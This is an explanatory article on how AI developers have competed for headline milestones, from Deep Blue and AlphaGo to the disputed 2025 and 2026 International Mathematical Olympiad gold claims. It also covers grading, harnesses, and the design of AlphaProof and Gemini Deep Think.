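# Competition between AI developers for headline capability milestones, and its effect on research priorities

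## What is a headline milestone, and how did AI developers come to compete for them?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and investors, and also to be the first to show that a machine can do a particular hard task. In 1997 the goal was to beat the world chess champion. In 2025 it was to earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for top school-age mathematicians. In 2026 it was to find proofs for famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI claims to have solved. The main rivals today are the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that train models near the best available level.

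A headline milestone is a capability result that outsiders can recognise as a first or a record. Outsiders understand roughly what was achieved. For example, few newspaper readers could follow a proof about fluid flow, but they would understand that mathematicians had tried to solve the problem for decades and failed. People can also judge whether the attempt succeeded, because there is a final score, a medal threshold or a proof for experts to check. Finally, somebody can be first, so a company that reaches the same result a month later gets much less credit.

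Scientists call the recognition for obtaining a result first "priority". Economists analyse races for priority with contest models, in which rivals put in effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers get little or nothing for theirs.

Outside of headline milestones, researchers usually measure progress in AI by comparing models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of a typical benchmark: a problem, a standard dataset with some examples held back for testing, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models by score. (Some newer leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead.) Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, where the task is to name the digit and the best methods now get about 99.87% right. An engineer who raised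 that figure by a hundredth of a percentage point would set a record, but few people outside the field would notice.

A benchmark score becomes a headline milestone when it crosses a line that outsiders care about, such as the average human score. Developers will spend a lot of money to reach one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

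Ranking AI systems by score began as a remedy for overclaiming. In the 1960s, researchers funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years but fell far short of both. After funding cuts, the agency still had no good way to measure progress. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, it settled on shared problems, public training data and a test on data the researchers had not seen.

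Product competition differs from competition for milestones because it has no finishing line. A company can sell a model because it is cheap, fast or dependable, which customers judge for themselves, and a firm in second place can do very well. In practice the two kinds of competition overlap, since a model that reaches medal standard in mathematics competitions may also be a better product. This makes the effects of rivalry hard to isolate.

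### The contests over games, 1997–2019

IBM staged the first of the modern contests. Its chess machine Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. After IBM's engineers improved it, Deep Blue won a six-game rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own history, calls this the first defeat of a reigning champion by a computer in a match under standard tournament controls. The words "in a match" matter because Deep Blue had already won a single game against Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue was a specialised system, built for one kind of task. It could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second, and IBM had hired grandmasters to advise the team.

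Being first could bring both prize money and publicity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, three of Deep Blue's creators shared the Fredkin Prize, which Carnegie Mellon University had held for 17 years for the first computer to beat a world chess champion. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, put IBM's spending on the match at about $5 million. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997), a chess column in the Spectator, repeated an estimate by unnamed experts that the company had gained $200 million worth of publicity. Nobody explained how they arrived at that number, so it is evidence only of what people at the time thought was at stake.

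Keene also pointed out that a one-point margin over six games proves little about who plays better chess. Kasparov wanted a third match, but IBM refused and set the machine to work on financial and medical data. "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on," a spokesperson said. Kasparov compared the company to an investor who takes his profits and runs. The machine ended up in the Smithsonian, and in 1999 IBM opened a Deep Computing Institute to apply what it had learned to business and technical problems.

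Deep Blue had faced a human champion but no serious corporate rival, whereas two technology companies pursued the same goal in the board game Go at the same time. Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, overcame this problem with a program called AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo* that one neural network proposed promising moves, so the search could ignore the rest, and a second estimated who was winning, so the search did not have to continue to the end of the game. The first network learned to imitate 30 million moves from human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in a private match. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with a paper in the journal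 Nature.

Facebook had a Go program as well. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described a system called darkforest, and by January 2016 an improved version had come third in an online tournament for Go programs. A little before midnight Pacific time on Tuesday 26 January, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on his page that the best human players could still beat the best Go programs and that his researchers were "getting close". Guarino's *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win at the Ancient Game* gives that time and puts Google's announcement about twelve hours later. *No Go*, a Guardian article by HAL 90210 (2016), puts the post on Wednesday morning, which it already was in London, and the gap at ten hours.

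Both writers thought the post was a spoiler, and Guarino had "no doubt" that Zuckerberg knew what was coming, though he gave no source. The timing fits, but Facebook also had fresh news that month, the tournament result and a revised paper, which alone could explain a post. It is also unclear how hard Facebook was racing. Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* counted one Facebook researcher on the problem, against 20 co-authors on DeepMind's paper. Gizmodo still called it a race to a milestone in its headline, *Google Just Beat Facebook in Race to Artificial Intelligence Milestone*.

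Facebook opened darkforest to the public in 2016, as *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017) records, and other researchers built on it. DeepMind went on to bigger matches with AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the age, in March 2016 and played the world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Hassabis and Silver then announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that there would be no more matches. They published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, promised a teaching tool for Go players, and said the team would turn to general algorithms that might help with science.

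The last big game contests were over video games, where players act continuously and see only part of the field. OpenAI chose Dota 2, a team game with a large professional circuit, and DeepMind chose the strategy game StarCraft II, for which it built a program called AlphaStar. In April 2019 OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, won two games in a row against OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) claimed that this was the first time an AI had beaten the world champions in an esport, and the first time one had beaten esports professionals on a livestream. The second claim rested on a comparison with its competitor, since OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had both beaten good professionals in private but then lost their live matches. As with Deep Blue, the win came with conditions. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* noted that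 the rules barred certain items and allowed only a fraction of the game's characters.

OpenAI had chosen Dota 2 because it expected the game to be a good testbed for general-purpose AI, and later found it was also a good way for the public to experience modern AI. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, told the audience that the match was the program's final public event and that the same learning code had already controlled a robotic hand (Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*). OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. DeepMind continued working on AlphaStar for some months and reported in Nature in October 2019 that the program had reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's public ladder.

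IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI all withdrew their programs from competition once they had the result they wanted. They may have done so because most of the value lay in being first, or because the researchers had learned what they could from the game. DeepMind and OpenAI both stressed, with some justification, that their methods were general, but the programs were specialised. AlphaGo, for example, could play only Go. OpenAI's paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), attributes its success mainly to scaling up existing techniques, with thousands of graphics processors running for months.

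### From games to examinations and open problems

The large language models of the 2020s are general-purpose models, meaning that one model can do many kinds of task without a separate design for each. They take in text and produce text, so a developer can give them any test that can be written as text. This made contests much easier to enter. Tests already existed in law, medicine, programming and mathematics, and unlike a new benchmark, they came with a record of how well people do.

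An article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, traces OpenAI's progress through increasingly difficult mathematics tests. Around 2021, the company gave grade-school word problems to some children between nine and twelve, who scored 60%, and to its model, whose score of 55% delighted the researchers. In 2023, a later model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance test. That year, OpenAI's best model scored 23% on the hardest questions in a test made from high-school competition problems; by the end of 2024, the score on that test was 95%. Models then mastered the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and moved on to problems that no human had solved.

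Each test was useful for only a short time, because once several companies scored close to 100%, none of them could claim a first on it. Open problems don't have this limitation, and because they have no answer key, in principle a model cannot have picked up the answer from its training data. Personal history may also have played a part. Many AI researchers had once entered these competitions themselves, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was one of nine students in his year with a perfect score on the Invitational.

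The stronger reason for the move to mathematics and coding is that a computer can often check the answer. For example, if a model is asked for the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 5, a one-line program can compare its answer with the correct one, 1, without anyone reading the working.

Proofs are harder to mark than final answers. Suppose two people are asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The first notes that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, and concludes that the sum is always even. The second writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), which is even. A program that compares final answers would pass both, because they reach the same true conclusion, but the first person's examples prove nothing about all the other odd numbers. Somebody who understands mathematics has to read the argument, which at olympiad level may run to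 pages.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, so the proof doesn't need a human grader. But a person or model must first write the whole argument in Lean, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

Questions with checkable answers are useful for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many such problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. AlphaGo's self-play worked on the same principle, since the rules of Go determine the winner without a human judge. Checkable answers make mathematics suitable for both contests and training, so even a developer with no rivals would have had a reason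 to work on it. Competition may therefore not fully explain the attention mathematics gets.

The same kind of training produced reasoning models, language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Their results depend partly on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a problem rather than during training. They also depend on the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. Credit is therefore harder to assign than it was with Deep Blue, when everybody knew which machine had won. When a company announces that its model has solved a problem, outsiders may not learn how much the model, the harness and the test-time compute each contributed.

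The competition could affect AI research in three ways, and evidence about one does not settle the others. First, it could change what developers research. Mint reports that when Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist in Texas, told her nine-year-old son that OpenAI had published a solution to a conjecture that had occupied her for over a decade, he replied that "they should solve cancer instead". Second, it could change how developers build their systems, particularly whether they focus on a specialised prover or a general-purpose model that they can also sell. Third, it could change how they claim their results, including how soon they announce them, who checks the work first, and how much they disclose about the conditions under which the results were achieved.

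## What happened when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both claimed olympiad gold?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced the same gold-medal score on the olympiad exam within two days of each other. They then argued publicly about who had been entitled to announce first and whose grading was valid.

Each country sends up to six school students to the IMO. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, using only writing and drawing instruments. Each problem calls for a proof and is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a team's leaders and a group of "coordinators" from the host organisation read each script separately, using a marking scheme approved by the jury of team leaders, and then meet to agree on the score. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, a coordinator's account of both years, vEnhance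 (2025) compares the leaders to defence attorneys and the coordinators to prosecutors, though the meetings are friendlier.

The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year because it depends on how other contestants do. At most half the contestants normally get a medal, and golds, silvers and bronzes should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve gets gold. The threshold was 29 points in 2024. In 2025 it was 35, the equivalent of five complete solutions, and 67 of the 630 contestants reached it.

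Both companies' models scored 35, the threshold for gold. According to vEnhance, 45 students also scored 35, which means that only 22 did better. If the jury had set the threshold one point higher, there would have been far fewer golds than the usual ratio suggests, and neither company could have claimed one. The year before, DeepMind's specialised systems had scored 28, one point short of gold.

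### July 2025, day by day

Some of the trouble was foreseeable. On 28 June, Jiang (2025) invited users of a Lean forum to guess how AI systems would do, in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*. Joseph Myers, who later attended the olympiad, described what a fair test would need. The coordinators who had marked the students on a problem should also mark the model's answer, and a model that made a hundred attempts should itself choose which to submit. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, worried that nobody knew which companies would take part, or which would keep quiet if they did badly. Myers added that a company in a hurry might announce its result while many of the people who could comment on it were busy at the olympiad or travelling home.

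Another contributor, Patrick Massot, had heard that DeepMind's formal-proof team did not want to compete, since a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He thought this might be a bluff. Google did compete, using a general-purpose Gemini model.

The organisers had invited several AI companies to a fringe event at that year's olympiad on Australia's Sunshine Coast, and these companies privately tested their models on the problems. According to a Reuters report on BNN Bloomberg, IMO judges certified the results of the companies that cooperated and asked them to publish on 28 July.

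The students received their medals on Saturday 19 July (still Friday night in California, so some American reports put the ceremony on Friday). That day Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the model had worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. Wei also published the proofs.

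*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer grader, complains that an AI company announced its result within an hour of the medal ceremony. The post does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI. The post also says that employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops during a dinner for the contestants and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by a second grader, describes the same thing happening at the closing party. Neither grader names the company with the laptops.

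Google DeepMind announced its own result on Monday 21 July. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported 35 points and complete solutions to five of the six problems, the same five that OpenAI's model had solved. They included a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that his company had held back because the IMO Board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Willison, in a blog post with the same title as Google's announcement, mentions a rumour that Google was really waiting for its own publicity department, then corrects it as inaccurate.

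Google also published before the organisers' date of 28 July. Dolinar told Reuters that on the Monday, two days after OpenAI's post, the IMO had allowed the cooperating companies to publish.

### What had the organisers asked OpenAI to do?

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, told TechCrunch that the IMO had invited OpenAI a few months earlier to take part in a formal-mathematics competition (republished by BusinessGhana, 2025). He said OpenAI declined because it thought systems that work in ordinary language were more worth pursuing, and that it did not know the IMO was also running an informal test with Google. He said OpenAI contacted the IMO once it had a gold-medal score, and the IMO told it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI told Reuters that it had permission from a member of the IMO's board.

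Myers reported a different view from the olympiad itself. At the closing party he spoke to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, who was happy for him to pass on the general sense of the jury and coordinators. They thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the event. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers said he was not speaking for the Board.

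These accounts are easier to reconcile than the argument on social media suggested. The organisers gave the 28 July date to the companies they were working with, which did not include OpenAI, and there is no evidence that OpenAI ever agreed to it. A board member could have asked OpenAI to wait for the ceremony without mentioning a later date, or without realising how strongly the coordinators felt. Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" is broader than the request Reuters described.

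OpenAI's account also has a weakness. The company knew from the invitation it had declined that the IMO was arranging something for AI developers, so it could have asked what the others had agreed to. It has not publicly named the board member, and the IMO did not respond to TechCrunch's questions, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what was said.

### Whose marks counted?

OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists to mark its model's proofs. Myers did not think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had been involved. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, told TechCrunch that the IMO has its own marking guidelines and that nobody could claim a gold-medal level without an evaluation that used them.

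Luong's objection is strongest for incomplete answers. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that marks depend on a confidential scheme, on what the team leaders argue, and on discussions among coordinators to keep marks consistent. Three medallists working alone have none of this to help them decide whether a partial proof deserves two points or three. But OpenAI claimed five complete proofs and nothing for the sixth problem, and any competent marker should give a complete proof seven points. In the discussion beneath the *Perspective*, a reader who had looked at both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they would most likely all get full marks, although OpenAI's answer to problem 4 goes in circles for a long time.

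OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the gold threshold, so losing one point on any of its five proofs would have put it below gold. The coordinators marked strictly that year. vEnhance, who marked problem 3, several times had to call over a senior colleague to assure a team leader that the marking scheme really was that harsh. OpenAI's score is probably right, but the olympiad's own markers confirmed only Google's result.

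Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" Google's results using the same criteria as for students. The volunteer grader, writing a day later, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of graders is very different from a process endorsed by all the officials. The other coordinator pointed out that no formal agreements or regulations covered AI participation at all. Neither named Google, and Dolinar's public confirmation makes it unlikely that Google had merely found a few willing graders. But Google did not say in its announcement how many coordinators read the proofs or how they agreed on the marks, so the graders' doubts about the procedure remain unanswered.

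In the olympiad's closing-day statement, part of which a participant posted in Jiang's forum thread, Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not check how much computing power a company had used, whether a human had helped, or whether the result could be reproduced. It could vouch only that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever produced it.

Dolinar's caveat was most likely written before OpenAI had announced anything and applied to every company that had tested a model. The statement mentions an event "later this morning", and OpenAI posted only after the closing ceremony. The press nevertheless took the caveat as a rebuke to OpenAI, as in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025). Google's announcement ends with much the same caveat, that the IMO had confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but had not validated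 the system, processes or underlying model.

Neither company had the equivalent of an invigilator, and the test conditions could make a large difference. Google had given its model high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. OpenAI ran many lines of reasoning in parallel, and Brown would say only that this was "very expensive". The mathematician Terence Tao, whom The Sizzle quoted, warned against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, when the competing teams had chosen their own test methods. In June, Buzzard had also raised the problem that a company can withhold a disappointing score, while the IMO publishes a student's score even if it is zero.

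Two months later, the competition between the companies moved to programming. On 17 September, Google announced that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals and had solved Problem C, a complex optimisation task that none of the university teams could solve (Breuer, 2025). The claim about Problem C is more useful for judging ability than the medal, because it doesn't depend on where the organisers set the medal threshold.

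A programming result from 2026 was reported with a kind of detail missing from the olympiad announcements of July 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system called Ultra-CC that entered that year's International Olympiad in Informatics live, with the same time limits, submission platform and internet restrictions as the students. It scored 535.4, beating the best student by 37.1 points. Because the team had adapted the system for the competition, it afterwards ran its general method five times as well, and the scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. These runs show that the live score was a little lucky or a little helped by the adaptations, and that the general method would usually have beaten the best student too.

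### Perfect scores in 2026

The next IMO took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July 2026. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, and the gold threshold fell back to 29.

This time two Chinese companies announced first. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, each claimed a score of 100%, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Huawei's system was called Celia and Xiaohongshu's was called dots-note-3.0. Xiaohongshu said no language model had previously received full marks "under the IMO's official judging process", a qualification that would also exclude results from anyone who had run the problems privately.

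The conditions are known mainly from Xiaohongshu's description. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers to the organisers within a set time, without human intervention. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, states that the organisers graded both companies' solutions. However, the IMO appears to have issued no public confirmation comparable to Dolinar's for Google in 2025, so it is safer to treat the two perfect scores as company claims.

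Xiaohongshu's result also needs a qualification. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that the developers used an internal harness built around a branch of the model. The harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. A user who runs the released model on its own shouldn't expect the same performance.

The best-documented official result of 2026 was more modest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Nemotron, a model from the chip company Nvidia, took part officially and scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. The official graders gave full marks to four of its proofs but only one point each to its attempts at problems 3 and 6. The developers had also used models to judge the proofs during the run, and these judges' final total was about 32 because they gave those two attempts more credit than the human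 graders did. The two-point error was small and did not affect the medal, but it was in the developer's favour. If the threshold had been 31 or 32, a team relying on its own judges would have announced a gold that the official graders had not awarded.

This is a reason to be cautious about another widely reported result. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. According to Jurnalul, agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers.

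Other tests suggest that Das was roughly right about what was possible, although scores depended on the harness as well as the model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models and gave each proof seven points if it included every essential step and none otherwise. A different model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in its provider's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, the harness under test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2 points higher in AutoFyn than in its provider's agent. The same switch raised the average score of GLM 5.2, a weaker model, from 20.7 to 32.0, which is above the gold threshold.

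*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) used another harness to get both GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 to solve all six problems, in versions written in a formal language and scored as right or wrong. Both teams were testing their own harnesses, so they had an interest in showing large gains. Even so, by the autumn of 2026 outsiders could get perfect or near-perfect scores from commercial models without help from the companies that had trained them.

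It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google entered in 2026, because AFP's report does not name either as an entrant. If they stayed away, the reasoning Massot had heard a year earlier would explain it well, since gold would no longer have been surprising.

The IMO does not seem to have published rules for AI entrants in 2026, but the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence did. Under its rules (IOAI, 2026), organisations registered in advance and received each set of three tasks when the matching student round began. They then had six hours to submit their answers to Kaggle, an online platform for data-science competitions, which scored every entry in the same environment. Each organisation still ran its own model, so outsiders could not see everything that happened during the six hours. But it was settled in advance who was competing and how their answers would be scored, which was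 not the case at the 2025 IMO.

### How long did the gold medal set anyone apart?

Within days of OpenAI and Google's announcements, other researchers reported getting Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already open to the public, to solve the first five problems of the 2025 olympiad. This wasn't an equal performance, because their prompts gave help that no student gets, such as a suggestion to use induction on the first problem. But the result suggested that the gap between the secret models and the public ones was smaller than the headlines implied.

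A year later the gap had closed. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models on the 2026 problems, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, scored 30. The run cost 12 cents, about 140 times less than Claude Fable 5's. Cline organised the test and makes the coding tool in which the models ran, so the figure is a vendor's. A score of 30 would have been well short of gold in 2025. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be only 12 dollars, for a result that had made headlines around the world the previous summer.

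The gold medals showed less than the headlines suggested. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. vEnhance independently noticed the same gap, calling the first five problems surprisingly accessible and the sixth "brutal". With hardly any problems of intermediate difficulty, the exam could not distinguish a model slightly better than its predecessors from one that was much better. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had distinguished results that might generate hype from results that would tell people something new, and the 2025 golds turned out to be mostly the first kind.

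The exam did not separate OpenAI from Google either, since both had solved the same five problems and claimed the same score. The only differences left to compete over were that OpenAI had announced first and that Google's marks were official.

TechCrunch suggested that companies care about such things because being seen by the public as ahead makes it easier to hire, and an olympiad result particularly impresses researchers who once competed. The companies' behaviour fits this explanation. OpenAI posted almost as soon as it believed it was allowed to, and somebody took laptops to a party to get a score a few days sooner. These actions show that people in the companies believed a few days mattered, although nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI gained any recruits or customers from its two-day lead.

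The organisers could restrain only the companies that had agreed to their request to wait. Those companies gave up the chance to be first, and a company outside the arrangement could take it.

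## Have general-purpose models displaced specialised systems?

Google DeepMind tackled the 2024 olympiad problems with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two specialised systems that only proved theorems. A year later it used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, and OpenAI also used a general-purpose model. Such models have since displaced specialised systems as the best-known olympiad entrants. In research mathematics, the two kinds more often work together, with a general-purpose model writing a proof and specialised software checking it.

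### The 2024 route: formal proofs and days of search

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account of AlphaProof, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how experts did the first step by hand, translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean as soon as the organisers released them. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, the mathematicians who had agreed to judge the answers, accepted this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve a problem once somebody had stated it formally. Problem 5 was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts' attempts on the first day failed.

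Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". AlphaProof could only prove or disprove a definite statement, so it needed candidate answers to test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model already available to the public, produced 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6, the hardest in the exam.

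AlphaProof then searched for a proof. People usually write Lean proofs using tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's neural network takes the current state of the proof as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean carries out the valid suggestions and rejects the rest. A search program explores the resulting tree of partial proofs, spending most of its time on branches that look close to completion and some on branches it has hardly tried. DeepMind adapted this design from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, by replacing the rules of the game with Lean.

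The network first learned to predict text in about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. This was far too little material for learning to solve olympiad problems, and mathematics, unlike Go, has no single starting position from which a program can play against itself. So the team used a version of Gemini to translate each of about a million ordinary-language problems into Lean several times, producing about 80 million formal problems. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the network trained on it.

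AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which encouraged short proofs. When a tactic split a goal into parts, only the longest branch counted. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two, and these take three and five further tactics to prove. The score is −(1 + 5) = −6, whereas counting every tactic would give −9. This rule favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again during the contest. Gemini and some simpler programs generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as easier or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could prove the original. It solved three olympiad problems this way, and each took two to three days.

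AlphaProof could not attempt the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked much of what was needed to state it, so AlphaGeometry 2 solved it instead. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, based on Gemini and trained on artificial geometry problems, with a symbolic engine that deduces facts about a diagram. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it found a solution 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem. The solution added a point to the diagram to create the similar triangles needed for the proof.

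Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, so the total was 28 points. AlphaProof also struggled with combinatorics on a set of 258 past olympiad problems. At its largest computing budget, it solved about three-quarters of the algebra and number theory problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems. Part of the difficulty was translation, because AlphaProof can only work on problems written in Lean. In a smaller sample, the automatic translator correctly translated 81% of algebra problems and 33% of combinatorics problems.

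AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were specialised systems, but they already depended on a general-purpose model, Gemini. It translated the training problems, guessed the answers, wrote the variants and was the basis for AlphaGeometry 2's language model.

### The 2025 route: ordinary language and heavy test-time compute

DeepMind had also tried a Gemini-based natural-language system on the 2024 problems, and thought the results showed great promise. Thang Luong, who led that work, went on to lead the 2025 entry. DeepMind was therefore already moving towards a general-purpose entrant a year before OpenAI announced its gold.

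The 2025 model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, read the official problems and wrote ordinary proofs within the 4.5-hour limit, with no expert translation. Luong and Lockhart explained that it explored several solutions at the same time and could combine them before giving a final answer. They also said it had received additional reinforcement learning on data about multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. They did not disclose the model's size, the number of solutions it explored in parallel or the computing power it used.

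OpenAI disclosed less about its training. Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute in his announcement, which Simon Willison reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei and his colleagues said the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier. A core team of three had spent about two months on the final push, with a lot of help from OpenAI's training and computing teams. The parallel reasoning involved several agents, but Noam Brown would not say much about how they worked.

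Wei said the team was first excited by progress on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. This would be an important advance if it holds up, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not work directly on proofs in English. But OpenAI has not explained how it decided which proofs to reward during training, so outsiders can't tell how much the method depends on mathematics, where experts nearly always eventually agree on whether a proof is correct.

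Wei defended not using Lean by arguing that informal reasoning could deal with far more of the world than formal languages could, but this meant that no program could certify the proofs. OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem 6 rather than a plausible but false proof. Brown regarded this as progress because mathematicians had complained to him about convincing wrong answers. However, a model that can detect its own failures is less reliable than a program that checks every step, and both companies still needed people to mark the five proofs.

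### How general were the 2025 models?

A system can be general in one respect and specialised in another, so it would help to test the model, its training data, its harness and its compute separately.

The test for the model is whether one fixed version, with no further training, also does well on unrelated tasks, and whether outsiders can use that version. In July 2025 outsiders could not run either company's entrant. OpenAI's was experimental, and Wei said the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Willison called Google's a "custom research model", and Google promised a version to trusted testers first and subscribers later. Breuer (2025) noted in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that by September subscribers could use a lightweight version of Deep Think,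 while Google used an advanced version for the programming contest. Results from the version on sale would not show exactly what the contest version could do.

The ideal way to test the effect of training data would be to retrain the model without the mathematics its developer specially selected and see how far the score fell. Only the developer can do this, and it would be expensive. Both developers had selected such data. Brown, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said that OpenAI had collected and curated high-quality mathematical data, which it would also use for future models. Google said it had given Gemini "access to a curated corpus" of solutions. This could mean that Gemini trained on the solutions, or that it could look them up during the exam, which would be much closer to an open-book exam. Brown ruled this out for OpenAI's model, but Google's announcement is unclear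 on the point.

A harness is easier to test, because outsiders can change either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed. In the AutoFyn tests on the 2026 problems, one model missed gold in one harness and reached it in another. A perfect score from an entrant such as Xiaohongshu's, which relied on a harness with tools, therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

Judging how much a result depends on compute requires scores at several compute levels, and AlphaProof is the only one of the three entrants whose developers published them. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 33.2% of a set of past olympiad problems with two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's own AI chip. With an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, or 360,000 times as much compute, it solved 58.3% of the same set. No such scores have been published for the 2025 models, so nobody outside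 the companies knows whether those models would have reached gold with a tenth of the compute or needed all that was available.

The table sets out what the developers disclosed on each point.

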